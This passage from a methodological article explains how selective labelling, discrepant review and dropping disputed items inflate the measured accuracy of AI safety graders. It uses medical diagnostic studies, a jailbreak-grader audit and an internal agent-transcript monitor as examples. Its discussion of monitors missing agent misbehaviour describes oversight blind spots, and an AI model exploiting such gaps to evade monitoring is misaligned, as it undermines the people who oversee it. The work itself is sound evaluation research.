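| 80% | 1,680 | 89.2% | 98.3% | 77.5% | 0.82 |
| All | 2,100 | 98.0% | 99.0% | 83.9% | 0.90 |

The developer has dropped 1,680 responses, or one in six. This removes 48% of the harmful responses but only 13% of the safe ones, because harmful responses in this population are more often borderline.

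Hiring more annotators can make this worse. If each annotator has a probability *p* of calling a response harmful, then *n* annotators working independently fail to agree with probability

1 − *p*<sup>n</sup> − (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>

If each annotator independently has a 75% chance of labeling an item unsafe and otherwise labels it safe, the chance that they disagree is 38% with two annotators, 56% with three and 76% with five. A developer who keeps only unanimous items therefore gets an easier validation set with five annotators than with two. A majority vote among the five would keep every item.

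Real disagreement rates vary a lot. The annotators in Quan and colleagues' refusal study disagreed on 9.5% of responses. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of a user's last message in medical conversations and asked human raters a harder question, whether the model's reply showed suitable uncertainty. Two independent clinicians gave the same label to only 37 of 50 replies (kappa 0.47), so keeping only the agreed items would have removed 26% of the set.

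Even a few exclusions can matter if they fall in a rare class. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) studied chat models that recommend films, toys and businesses and often name items that aren't in the catalogue. A language model graded whether each recommended title was in it. The human annotator could not decide on four of the 205 titles in the validation sample, and Ravikumar dropped them. Those four were only 2% of the sample, but two of them were among the five film titles sampled as absent from the catalogue, and the remaining three were too few to give a usable specificity for films.

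### Tests and graders that give no clear answer

In medicine, the ambiguity is often in the test result itself. Kohn and colleagues compare studies of bedside ultrasound scans for blood clots in the leg. Two studies, with 146 patients in total, found a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%, but they enrolled patients by convenience and may have left out unclear scans. A third study enrolled 183 consecutive patients and required the operator to answer yes or no every time. It found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. Leaving out unclear scans is a plausible reason for the gap, though the studies may have differed in other ways.

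Graders also sometimes fail to give a verdict. One of the four that Afrasyab used, Grok 4.3, returned nothing for 2 of 200 replies because its provider's biosafety filter blocked them, and Afrasyab left those two out of Grok's totals. Two missing verdicts make little difference, but in a study of harm, a filter like this would probably block the most alarming responses first, and leaving them out could distort the grader's measured sensitivity.

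In its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises against discarding unclear test results. One option it gives is to calculate everything twice, counting the unclear results first as positive and then as negative. Pavlou and colleagues describe a harsher rule, called "intention to diagnose", which counts every unclear result as an error. They cite a pooled analysis of CT scans of the heart's arteries in which this rule gave an area under the curve (a summary of accuracy where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect) of 0.93. Other ways of handling the unreadable scans gave 0.96 to 0.99.

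### Re-reviewing the disagreements

After annotators label the items, the developer can compare their labels with the grader's verdicts. Some of the disagreements will be annotators' mistakes, so it seems fair to have a senior reviewer check them again and correct the labels. This also takes less work than reviewing every item, because the reviewer can skip those where the label and the grader agree. Medical researchers call this discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution.

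In *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test*, Alonzo and Pepe (1998) trace the method back to at least 1984 and list its use on tests for about ten infections. They credit Hadgu with first raising concerns in 1996. Within two years, Hadgu, Miller, and the team of Lipman and Astles had all shown, with algebra and numerical examples, that the method makes a new test look too accurate even if the reviewer is never wrong.

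The algebra is short. Call the four cells of the original table *a* to *d*:

| | Labelled harmful | Labelled safe |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | *a* | *b* |
| Not flagged | *c* | *d* |

The reviewer sees only *b* and *c*. Suppose the reviewer changes *x* of the labels in *b* to harmful and *y* of those in *c* to safe. Then:

- Sensitivity goes from *a* / (*a* + *c*) to (*a* + *x*) / (*a* + *x* + *c* − *y*).
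- Specificity goes from *d* / (*b* + *d*) to (*d* + *y*) / (*d* + *y* + *b* − *x*).

Neither can fall, whatever the reviewer decides. Nobody re-reviews the responses that the grader and the annotators both got wrong, because those are in *a* and *d*.

The FDA calls re-reviewing only the disagreements "just a more complicated wrong solution", and its guidance gives a worked example with 220 patients. A new test agrees with an older, imperfect one on 211 of them, or 95.9%. When the nine disagreements are checked against a true reference standard, the new test is right in eight, and correcting the table raises agreement to 99.5%. But both tests were wrong about seven of the 211 patients on whom they agreed. The new test actually detected 44 of 51 sick patients, or 86%, while the corrected table shows 45 of 46, or 98%.

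Alonzo and Pepe show the same thing with real data from 324 people tested for chlamydia at two clinics in China and Taiwan. The new test had a sensitivity of 87.0% against cell culture, which misses some infections. Re-testing the ten disagreements with a DNA test raised this to 92.3%. DNA results were also available for the 294 people who had tested negative on both methods, and they revealed two more infections. When everyone who was positive on either culture or the DNA test was counted as infected, the sensitivity was 82.8%. If the DNA test had found nine extra infections instead of two, the sensitivity would have been 66.7%. The group that discrepant analysis leaves out of re-testing is usually the largest, so even a small error rate there can change the sensitivity estimate a lot.

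### How much the reviewer matters

Suppose the annotators mislabel a random 5% of responses in the invented population. The rows below show what the developer would measure under different kinds of review.

| Labels used | Sensitivity | Specificity | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels for everything | 75.2% | 95.8% | 93.8% |
| Annotators' labels, no review | 52.4% | 95.4% | 89.4% |
| Perfect reviewer settles disagreements | 76.6% | 96.0% | 94.1% |
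| Coin toss settles disagreements | 73.6% | 97.7% | 94.7% |
| Reviewer sides with the grader in half of the disagreements where the grader is wrong | 89.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |

The second row shows why people find discrepant analysis attractive. With 9,000 safe responses, a 5% error rate creates 450 false "harmful" labels, and most of these count as misses because the grader didn't flag them. A perfect reviewer removes nearly all of the resulting bias, leaving estimated sensitivity only 1.4 points too high. Alonzo and Pepe cite work by Green and colleagues showing that discrepant analysis is sometimes less biased than using the imperfect reference alone. Agreement is a poor measure of whether the review worked, because flipping a coin produces more agreement than a perfect reviewer does.

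The good result for the perfect reviewer depends on the annotators' errors being unrelated to the grader's. Suppose instead that the annotators mislabel only 120 responses (1.2% rather than 5%), all of them borderline harmful ones that the grader also missed, such as vague answers with one dangerous detail near the end. A perfect reviewer of the disagreements would find no labels to correct, and the measured sensitivity would be 85.5%.

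Kohn and colleagues think errors in medical tests are more often related than unrelated, because a mild case is hard for every method to detect. In one study of whooping cough, a DNA test found 10 of 27 true infections, or 37%. Culture had found only eight of the 27, and the DNA test detected five of those eight, so its sensitivity appeared to be 62.5% when measured against culture.

The last row of the table requires only a somewhat deferential reviewer, and a reviewer that works like the thing under test can be one. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens* looked at four studies that had used DNA-based methods to settle disagreements about a DNA-based test, a design expected to favour that test. The results were mixed. The reviewing method usually supported the new test where only that test had found a germ, but more often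 supported the older methods where only they had found one. Similarly, a language model asked to settle disagreements about a safety grader may share the grader's blind spots, as other models did with Jev.

A human reviewer can also defer to the grader. Hiding the grader's verdict doesn't help much if the reviewer can see the original label and knows that only disagreements are reviewed, since the verdict must then be the opposite of the label. Mixing in some responses on which the grader and annotators agreed would hide the verdict and let the reviewer find errors they share. According to the FDA, an unbiased estimate requires checking at least some of the agreed cases and using a reviewer that meets the standard of a true reference.

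Studies have continued to re-test only the disagreements despite criticism of the practice. In *Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay*, re-testing the discordant specimens raised the measured sensitivity of a test for one pneumonia bacterium from 91% to 100% and its specificity from 96% to 100%. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* sent 62 discrepant results for further testing and then reported a higher agreement figure. By contrast, *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* re-tested 86 disagreements with a third method, which agreed with the new test in 64% of them, but left the original results unchanged.

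The closest medical parallel to a safety grader is probably software that reads photographs of culture plates. *Automated Scoring of Chromogenic Media for Detection of Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus* compared such software with technologists' readings and sent only the images on which the two disagreed back to a supervisor or laboratory director. The reviewers found that the technologist had missed a colony on some plates. This review could not detect colonies that both the technologist and the software had missed.

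Reviewing disagreements is useful for learning why a grader fails. The plate reviewers, for instance, could attribute the disagreements to leftover specimen material, borderline colours and human oversights. But using the corrected labels to recalculate the grader's accuracy can inflate the result.

### When annotators see the grader's verdict

If annotators can see the grader's decisions, the grader's errors can enter the labels from the start. Medical writers call this review bias and treat it as a form of incorporation bias, in which the test under study helps determine the reference standard. Kohn and colleagues expect it to raise both measured sensitivity and measured specificity. In a heart failure study they give as an example, two cardiologists made the reference diagnosis after seeing each patient's chest X-ray. An enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart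 failure, which mostly shows that the cardiologists had relied on it.

Even careful annotators can produce this effect. Suppose they label every clear response correctly but adopt the grader's label on 30% of the borderline responses it gets wrong. Only 162 of 10,000 labels change, yet measured sensitivity rises from 75.2% to 82.7% and kappa from 0.67 to 0.76.

Ravikumar admits that the labelling form in the recommender study displayed the grader's verdict. To test whether this had mattered, 59 items were relabelled with the verdict hidden, and 56 of the labels stayed the same. However, the second form also offered a partly different list of catalogue entries, and all three changes involved entries that differed between the forms. Ravikumar calculates that a study of this size had only a 35% chance of detecting a ten-point effect, and concludes that the two sets of labels agree closely, but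 not that the annotator was free of influence.

An earlier round of the same study had a more obvious fault. The annotator chose from catalogue entries found by one of the matching programs under test. If the program failed to find the right entry, the annotator never saw it and could not record a miss, so the program's sensitivity was measured at exactly 100% on the catalogue where it made the most errors. Ravikumar discarded those labels. Something similar would happen if a harm grader highlighted the passages it flagged as suspicious in a long response and the annotators read only those.

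A study with this bias can still be informative if its results are bad. Kohn and colleagues describe an evaluation of X-rays for finding faulty brain shunts, the tubes that drain excess fluid. The neurosurgeons who made the final diagnosis had seen the X-rays, which should have inflated the test's apparent accuracy, but its sensitivity was still inadequate. Similarly, a safety grader that does poorly against annotators who knew its verdicts is unlikely to do better against annotators who didn't.

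### Items with no right answer

The best argument for dropping disputed items is that some of them have no correct label. If a response gives half of a dangerous procedure and experts split evenly on whether that counts as harm, marking the grader wrong for agreeing with one side penalises it for a vague definition. In the invented population, the grader matches the reference label on 74% of borderline responses. If a new annotator would match that label on 75%, the grader does about as well as a person on these responses, and its errors there don't show that it is a bad grader.

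However, annotators disagree for several reasons. One may have missed a sentence, or two may have read the instructions differently, and in those cases better labelling would find a right answer. The cause of a disagreement can't be determined from the labels alone. A rule that drops every disputed item therefore also removes responses that are difficult but not ambiguous, which are the ones a grader most needs to be tested on.

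Dropping an item is easier to defend when the question doesn't apply to it. Afrasyab found that automatic deletion had left some prompts that a model could still answer safely, and others that only asked for help with rewriting or paperwork, where showing uncertainty was irrelevant. The study reports results for all 50 replies and for the 28 that the author, a physician, judged to concern a clinical decision with important information missing. The four graders together approved 21 percentage points more replies than the human consensus did on all 50, and 29 points more on the 28. Removing the ill-suited items made the graders look worse, so exclusions don't always make a grader look better. This also suggests that the author didn't choose the exclusions to help the graders, although the author was also one of the three human raters behind the consensus.

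The choice of human reviewer can matter as much as the choice of items. One clinician approved 52% of the replies and the other 70%, while the four graders approved between 66% and 84%. All four graders were clearly more lenient than the first clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the second. Afrasyab compared the graders with each clinician separately, which showed this difference where a single consensus label would have hidden it.

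### Keeping disputed items in the results

Kohn and colleagues recommend giving ambiguous test results their own row in the table. For graders, where the ambiguity is often in the human labels, the natural equivalent is an extra column. With 80% of the borderline responses in dispute, the invented grader's table would be:

| | Agreed harmful | Disputed | Agreed safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
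| Flagged | 464 | 528 | 135 | 1,127 |
| Not flagged | 56 | 1,152 | 7,665 | 8,873 |
| Total | 520 | 1,680 | 7,800 | 10,000 |

Nearly half of the grader's flags are on disputed responses. Anyone who uses the grader to estimate an attack success rate will count those flags, even if the validation study left such responses out.

Readers can also use the table to apply the FDA's idea of counting unclear results both ways. Counting every disputed response as harmful gives a sensitivity of 45.1% and a specificity of 98.3%, while counting every one as safe gives 89.2% and 93.0%. The true values, 75.2% and 95.8%, lie in between. The range for sensitivity is wide because there are three times as many disputed responses as agreed harmful ones. A developer who reported only the 89.2% would be hiding this uncertainty.

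Another option is to replace the yes-or-no label with a probability, such as the share of annotators who called the response harmful. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is that share for response *i*, and *g*<sub>i</sub> is 1 when the grader flags it and 0 otherwise, then

sensitivity = Σ *p*<sub>i</sub>*g*<sub>i</sub> / Σ *p*<sub>i</sub>

If three-quarters of annotators agree with the reference label on each disputed response, the grader's sensitivity is 62.7% rather than 75.2%, because the formula gives partial weight to a minority opinion that a response is harmful. The formula measures agreement with an annotator picked at random. Annotators also disagree with each other, so a new annotator would score 73.3%, which is a fairer target for the grader than 100%. The method needs several labels per response, since a share based on two annotators can only be 0, 50% or 100%.

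For most developers, the easiest improvement is to report the results with and without the disputed items, along with how many there were and how often the grader flagged them. A grader with a kappa of 0.82 on the undisputed responses and 0.67 on all of them could be usable, but a reader who sees only the 0.82 can't tell how much removing the disputed items raised it.

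## Labelling only the responses that a grader flags

Most human review in safety work starts from a grader's flags. Moderators work through a queue of flagged conversations, and red-teamers read the attempts that a grader counted as successes. Reviewers rarely read the unflagged responses, so they rarely see the harm that the grader missed.

Labelling only flagged responses is an extreme form of partial verification. If reviewers labelled only the 1,127 flagged responses in the invented population, they would find 752 harmful ones and 375 safe ones. Because the grader flagged every response in this set, its sensitivity would appear to be 100% and its specificity 0%. The true figures are 75.2% and 95.8%.

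One medical study comes remarkably close to this extreme. *Pediatric appendectomy* (1995) covered 1,366 children whose appendixes surgeons had removed at US military hospitals over 12 months. The appendix turned out to be diseased in 1,209 of the children and normal in 157. Kohn and colleagues look at what this study implies about pain in the lower right of the abdomen, a classic sign of appendicitis. As a test for the disease, the pain was 96% sensitive and 5% specific, which corresponds to roughly these counts:

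| | Appendicitis | Normal appendix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain in the lower right | 1,161 | 149 | 1,310 |
| No pain there | 48 | 8 | 56 |
| Total | 1,209 | 157 | 1,366 |

Every child in the table had an operation, and surgeons seldom operate on a child without this pain. The table leaves out children who came to a hospital with some other stomach ache and went home without surgery. Most of them had neither the pain nor the disease, so including them would have made the pain look more useful as a sign of appendicitis. Without them, the pain was about equally common in children with and without appendicitis, and so it seems useless for diagnosis. Kohn and colleagues conclude that the figures show instead that a child almost has to have this pain to get an appendectomy.

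In *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, Newman and Kohn (2020) call this the most extreme example they know, and note that studies with a wider range of children got quite different results. The original researchers set out to describe surgical care, not to test a symptom, so it is a mistake to read their percentages as the sign's accuracy in all children with stomach ache.

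### Why sensitivity rises and specificity falls

As before, *a* and *b* are the harmful and safe responses that a grader flags, and *c* and *d* the harmful and safe ones that it doesn't. Reviewers label everything the grader flagged and a random share *r* of the rest. On average, the labelled set then contains *a*, *b*, *rc* and *rd* responses of the four kinds, so:

- Measured sensitivity = *a* / (*a* + *rc*)
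- Measured specificity = *rd* / (*b* + *rd*)

Both are correct when *r* is 1. As *r* shrinks, the first formula includes fewer misses, so sensitivity rises, and the second includes fewer correctly passed responses, so specificity falls. If reviewers label only some of the flagged responses, the formulas still work when *r* is the labelled share of the unflagged responses divided by the labelled share of the flagged ones.

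Precision is *a* / (*a* + *b*), which doesn't depend on *r*. The diagnostic odds ratio, *ad* / *bc*, doesn't change either, because *r* cancels.

The table below applies this to the invented grader.

| Responses that reviewers label | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 75.2% | 95.8% | 66.7% | 93.8% |
| All flagged, no others | 100% | 0% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
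| All flagged, plus a random 5% of the rest | 98.4% | 53.5% | 66.7% | 75.3% |
| Equal numbers of flagged and unflagged | 96.0% | 74.5% | 66.7% | 82.0% |
| All flagged, with the rest counted as safe | 100% | 95.9% | 66.7% | 96.3% |

The 5% sample adds 444 of the 8,873 unflagged responses, of which about 12 are harmful and 431 safe. Those 12 represent 248 misses in the population, while each of the 752 harmful responses that the grader caught represents only itself. Counting them all equally leaves out most of the misses and makes the percentages badly wrong. A developer who knows the sampling rates can fix this by weighting the labels.

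Labelling equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses, such as 200 of each, over-represents flagged responses, because the grader flags only 11% of the population. Youden's J comes out at 0.705, close to the true 0.710, only because the errors in sensitivity and specificity almost cancel.

Unlike a set of clear cases, these samples make overall agreement look worse than it is, except in the last row. A developer who reports only sensitivity would still greatly oversell the grader. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example of a cancer scan that doctors could misjudge in the same way. Of 500 patients, 75 of the 100 with abnormal scans had a biopsy, but only 40 of the 400 with normal scans did. Among the biopsied patients, the scan has a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 58%.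 Correcting for the difference in biopsy rates gives a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 91%.

Results from real grader studies can be misread in the same way. The human labellers in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* found one false flag among 100 flagged responses and 13 misses among 100 unflagged ones. Calculating sensitivity directly from those counts gives 99 out of 112, or 88%. That would be right if the grader had flagged half of all responses. If it had flagged 20%, the same labels would imply a sensitivity of about 66%.

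In the last row of the table, the reviewers label only the flagged responses, and the developer assumes that the rest are safe. Sensitivity is again 100% by construction, but this error is the hardest to spot because specificity is almost exactly right and agreement is high. The commentary *Diagnostic efficacy of fecal markers combined with alarm symptoms* describes a milder form of this problem in a recent medical study. The study tried to separate children whose stomach pain had a physical cause from those with functional pain, for which doctors can find no physical cause. Only 69 of 347 children had an endoscopy, and the doctors chose them using the same alarm symptoms and stool marker that the study was evaluating. The best strategy appeared to have a sensitivity of 90.6%, but some of the children who never had an endoscopy could have had a disease that nobody found.

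### When precision survives

Precision is unaffected only if the flagged responses that get labels are a fair sample of all the flagged responses. de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, explain that predictive values stay unbiased when the test result alone determines who gets the reference standard, but become biased if other information about the patient plays a part. In one prostate cancer study they cite, 145 of 1,000 men qualified for a biopsy, but 54 of the 145 didn't have one, for unknown reasons, so we don't know whether the 91 who did were typical.

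A review queue can raise or lower measured precision, depending on which flags reviewers label. Suppose reviewers take the invented grader's highest-scoring flags first and run out of time after labelling all 392 clearly harmful responses and half of the 660 borderline ones. They would measure 79% precision instead of 66.7%. If they instead skipped the 392 as too obvious to check and labelled all the remaining flags, they would measure 49%.

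The unflagged responses that do get labelled can be just as unrepresentative. Newman and Kohn describe a study in which doctors and nurses judged how far the yellow colour of jaundice had spread down newborns' bodies. Jaundice below the nipple line was 97% sensitive and 19% specific for a high level of bilirubin, the chemical that causes the colour. However, the study included only babies who were already due to have a blood test, and the decision to test depended partly on how yellow they looked. A baby who didn't look very yellow might still have been tested because of a known blood-group problem, which makes high bilirubin more likely. Such babies would make a reassuring skin examination look less reliable than it is.

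Something similar must have happened with the appendicitis patients. About 48 of the 56 children without pain in the lower right abdomen (86%) had appendicitis. That can't be typical of children whose stomach aches elsewhere. Surgeons presumably operated on these 56 because other signs pointed strongly to the disease. The formulas above therefore don't fully describe this study, and no choice of *r* would recover the true accuracy of the sign.

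In safety work, the unflagged responses that people do read are often ones that a user complained about. Those are more likely to be harmful than a random unflagged response, so treating them as a random sample would exaggerate the number of misses.

### How often medical researchers overlooked it

Broemeling's *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* (2011) reports how often older reviews found verification bias. Greenes and Begg found bias that the investigators had not recognised in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980. Reid, Lachs and Feinstein found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major journals. Philbrick, Horwitz and Feinstein found it in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease. The reference standard for that disease is an angiogram, an invasive X-ray of the heart's arteries, which doctors mostly order for patients who have already tested positive on another test.

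*Verification bias an underrecognized source of error* (2011) reviewed three years of articles in four radiology journals. Of the 776 articles that used sensitivity or specificity as an outcome, 211 had potential verification bias, and the authors acknowledged it in 17.1% of those. In the other 175 or so, 23% of the total, the authors didn't mention it. That share is close to the 26% from three decades earlier. The comparison is loose because the two reviews covered different kinds of tests and may have used different criteria, but the problem was clearly still common.

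The bias can go away when the reference standard becomes routine. Kohn and colleagues give the example of headache as a sign that a stroke comes from bleeding rather than a blocked artery. In the 1980s, doctors were more likely to order a brain scan if the patient had a headache, so a study of scanned patients would have overstated the sensitivity of headache and understated its specificity. By 2013, emergency doctors commonly scanned anyone with sudden neurological symptoms, with or without a headache.

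### Queues, audits and filters in AI safety

Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues point out in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* (2008) that sending only selected patients for further tests is good medical practice but a bad starting point for research. Similarly, moderators who want to stop harm find more of it per hour by reviewing flagged responses, but the records from their queue are a bad starting point for estimating the grader's accuracy.

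The temptation to label only flagged responses is greatest with long AI agent transcripts. Reviewers can check a flag by going to the suspicious step, but they have to read all of an unflagged transcript to clear it. De Groot and colleagues describe the same difficulty with scans for cancer that has spread, where a surgeon can take a sample from a bright spot but has no spot to sample if the scan shows nothing.

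SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI ran an automated monitor over tens of millions of its internal coding transcripts in five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, which went to human reviewers, and many of these came from deliberate tests. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and offers this as evidence that it doesn't miss much. The comparison is useful because the reports didn't depend on the monitor. But employees can only report what they notice, and those incidents are probably easier for a monitor to catch as well. If there were 20 million transcripts, one missed incident per 20,000 transcripts would add up to 1,000, about as many as the conversations that set off alerts.

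In medicine, checking positives thoroughly and negatives lightly is called differential verification. Newman and Kohn illustrate it with ultrasound scans for intussusception, a condition in which part of a child's bowel slides into the next part. Every child with a positive scan had a definitive X-ray examination, but most children with negative scans were only observed. The measured sensitivity was 93%. If 10% of the observed children had a case that would have shown on the X-ray but cleared up by itself, the sensitivity would have been 76%. Similarly, if a grader doesn't flag an agent's misbehaviour and it causes no visible trouble, nobody counts it as a miss.

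Audits that use language models to search for errors tend to produce good evidence about precision and little about sensitivity. *One note in three* (2026) examined three AI scribes, which write up medical consultations from a transcript. Language models found and verified 618 errors. Human reviewers formally checked two samples of these errors and confirmed 20 of 21 in one and 12 of 12 in the other. The companion paper *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) states that no one has measured what share of all the errors the search found.

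Even the precision is uncertain here, because the reviewers also saw 13 suspected errors that the models had rejected, and they accepted all 13 as real. Either the models had rejected real errors, or the reviewers tended to agree with anything presented as an error. *One note in three* acknowledges that its checks can't rule out the second explanation.

Researchers also use graders as filters to save on labelling. *ToxicChat* (2023), a collection of user messages to chatbots, used an automated toxicity scorer called Perspective to filter out 4,668 messages with very low scores. The researchers treated these as non-toxic, had people label 2,931 others, and evaluated models on the human-labelled part. They expected the filtered messages to make little or no difference to the assessment of a model. That is reasonable for precision, since most models would flag few of these messages, but less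 safe for sensitivity. If 1% of the filtered messages were toxic, the evaluation would leave out about 47 toxic messages. Other models may well miss the same messages, and their measured sensitivity would not reflect it.

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) also used Perspective scores to choose which outputs people would label, because a random sample would have contained too few high-scoring ones. Human ratings of the high-scoring outputs showed that Perspective often exaggerated the toxicity of detoxified models. Sampling by score was a good way to find those false alarms, but it could not by itself show how much toxicity Perspective had missed overall.

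Using several graders and labelling whatever any of them flags reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) used this approach to find relevant papers for a literature review. Four screening workflows together selected 922 records for full reading and left out 209. A later run with another language model picked 13 of the 209. On a second look at the titles and abstracts, 11 were clearly irrelevant, but the other two should have been selected. Nobody has checked the full text of the 209, so the number of relevant papers among them is unknown.

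Labelling unflagged responses can reveal many more grader errors than labelling flagged ones alone. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) had people label responses on both sides of its grader's verdict, and found 84 disagreements. In 74 of them, the grader had passed a response that the human labeller considered a successful attack, and in the other 10 it had flagged a response that the labeller considered safe. Reviewers then looked at all 84 again without seeing the earlier verdicts, and confirmed 58 of the misses and 8 of the false alarms. A team that had labelled only the flagged responses would have found the 8 false alarms and none of the 58 misses. The true number of errors may be higher than 66, because the reviewers did not recheck responses on which the grader and the labeller agreed.

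## One audit of jailbreak graders, re-read for selection effects

A jailbreak is a prompt or other trick that gets a model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) compared four automated graders with 6,642 human labels on responses to attempted jailbreaks and found that the graders often did little better than chance. This is alarming because most published attack success rates depend on a grader. But people labelled only responses that another grader had already flagged. The audit is therefore a case of partial verification, and its finding applies to a narrower group of responses than the title suggests.

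### How the audit chose its responses

The audit took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and ran a range of attacks on four models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-32B, and a small and a large version of Gemma. A grader called StrongREJECT screened the responses, and people labelled ones that it flagged. They judged 1,437 of the 6,642 to be harmful, which is 22%. (The paper's text appears to swap the percentages for harmful and safe responses. The conference listing has the same abstract as the March version, and there seems to be no correction or published reply as of early December 2026.)

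For the main comparison, the researchers balanced the data so that harmful and safe responses were equally common for every combination of model and attack. This left 2,746 responses, so the balanced set must contain about 1,373 of the 1,437 harmful responses but only 1,373 of the 5,205 safe ones. A grader that flags every response or none scores 50% on such a set, as does random guessing on average.

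The four graders' average accuracy was 57% according to the text, or 53% according to a figure caption. HarmBench's classifier scored as low as 45% on Llama's responses to the plain requests, with no attack applied, and up to 58% on those of the larger Gemma. When Gao checked the same classifier on HarmBench's validation set, it was right on 90.1% of responses. Changing a grader's threshold wouldn't have helped much. For JailJudge, another of the four, the area under the curve on Llama's responses was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack.

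### When two graders make the same mistakes

Suppose a screening grader and a tested grader each flag 5% of safe responses, and half of those flags coincide. For 10,000 safe responses, the table is:

| | Tested grader flags | Tested grader passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening grader flags | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Screening grader passes | 250 | 9,250 | 9,500 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

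The tested grader has a specificity of 95%. If people label only the top row, they will measure 50%.

This drop depends entirely on the graders sharing errors. If their false flags were unrelated, only 25 would coincide, and the tested grader's specificity in the top row would be 95%, as it should be. Medical statisticians call the sharing conditional dependence. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* describes it with a covariance term *c*:

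P(both flag a safe response) = *f*<sub>1</sub>*f*<sub>2</sub> + *c*

where *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub> are the two false-flag rates. Here the left side is 2.5% and the product is 0.25%, so *c* is 0.0225. The largest possible value for these two graders is 0.0475. The medical paper's simulations set *c* halfway up its range to represent moderate dependence, so the half-overlap in the example isn't extreme.

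Measured sensitivity goes up instead. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests are positively dependent, the second is more sensitive among people who tested positive on the first. These are the usual directions of error under partial verification, except that here the sample was selected using a related grader rather than the one under test.

The two effects combine neatly if both graders have the same sensitivity and specificity, and if their verdicts have the same correlation ρ among harmful responses as among safe ones. Youden's J on the screening grader's flags is then

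J (flagged responses) = (1 − ρ) × J (all responses)

and accuracy on a balanced set is (1 + J)/2. The table below applies this to two graders that are each as good as the one in the invented population.

| Correlation | Sensitivity on flagged responses | Specificity on flagged responses | Accuracy on a balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.2% | 95.8% | 85.5% |
| 0.27 | 81.9% | 70.0% | 75.9% |
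| 0.60 | 90.1% | 38.3% | 64.2% |
| 0.80 | 95.0% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |

The bottom row shows a grader that always gives the same verdict as the screening grader. It scores exactly 50%, however accurate both graders are, because it flags every response in the set. Accuracy near 50% on the responses StrongREJECT flagged therefore means that a grader adds little information beyond StrongREJECT's flag. The grader could be useless, or it could be a good one that works much like StrongREJECT.

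### How much of the result selection can explain

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how strongly language models' errors correlate when they choose the better of two responses. On pairs from a safety dataset, the average correlation was 0.27 for ten graders built from five open models and 0.60 for three frontier models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average of 0.39 among nine models judging whether one sentence follows from another. Differences in item difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 7% of the gap between that panel's accuracy and what independent graders would have achieved.

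A correlation of 0.60 would reduce the invented grader's accuracy from 85.5% to 64%, so selection could easily account for most of the fall towards chance. Selection alone would reduce it to 57% only if the correlation were about 0.80, which is higher than either study found. An accuracy of 57% with a correlation of 0.60 would imply a J of 0.35 on all responses, about half the invented grader's. So the audited graders were probably worse on these responses than their validation figures suggest, though perhaps much better than a coin toss.

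This calculation is rough because the correlations come from other tasks and from general chat models. Specialised safety graders may be more alike, since developers often train one grader on another's output, as HarmBench's developers did with GPT-4's labels. According to the *StrongREJECT documentation*, one of the grader's two versions is a small Gemma model fine-tuned on the other's verdicts.

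The results for plain requests also point towards selection. Schwinn and colleagues attribute the graders' failures largely to attacks and models that distort the style of the responses. Responses to plain requests should be less distorted because there is no attack, yet they were among the hardest of Llama's responses to grade. Selection would explain this simply. A safety-trained model refuses most plain harmful requests, and screening removes most of these refusals, which are easy to grade. The safe responses that remain are the ones StrongREJECT had already misjudged as harmful.

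The areas under the curve also come from flagged responses, so they don't resolve the question. Scoring every plain refusal near zero would not raise a grader's area under the curve.

The labels also aren't enough to calculate StrongREJECT's specificity. Assuming people labelled every response it flagged, its 5,205 false flags would give a false-flag rate of 5% if the models produced about 104,000 safe responses, and 50% if they produced about 10,400. Its sensitivity is even less certain, since nobody looked for harm among the responses it passed. *A two-stage Bayesian method for estimating accuracy and disease prevalence* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2014) deals with a medical version of this problem, in which doctors don't follow up people who test negative on two related screening tests. The disease rate in that group can't be worked out from such data without further assumptions.

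### Why the flagged responses still matter

An attack success rate counts only what the grader flags, so researchers who use StrongREJECT to compare attacks need to know what share of its flags are right. By the labellers' standard, nearly four in five of the labelled flags were wrong. Labelling only flags doesn't bias this figure as long as they are typical of all the grader's flags.

Schwinn and colleagues also found that precision varied between attacks. They multiplied each attack's success rate by the precision of the flags it produced, a correction that ignores harm the grader missed. On the smaller Gemma, the attack that ranked first before the correction ranked last after it. This is the most useful result in the paper, since researchers mostly use these rates to rank attacks and defences.

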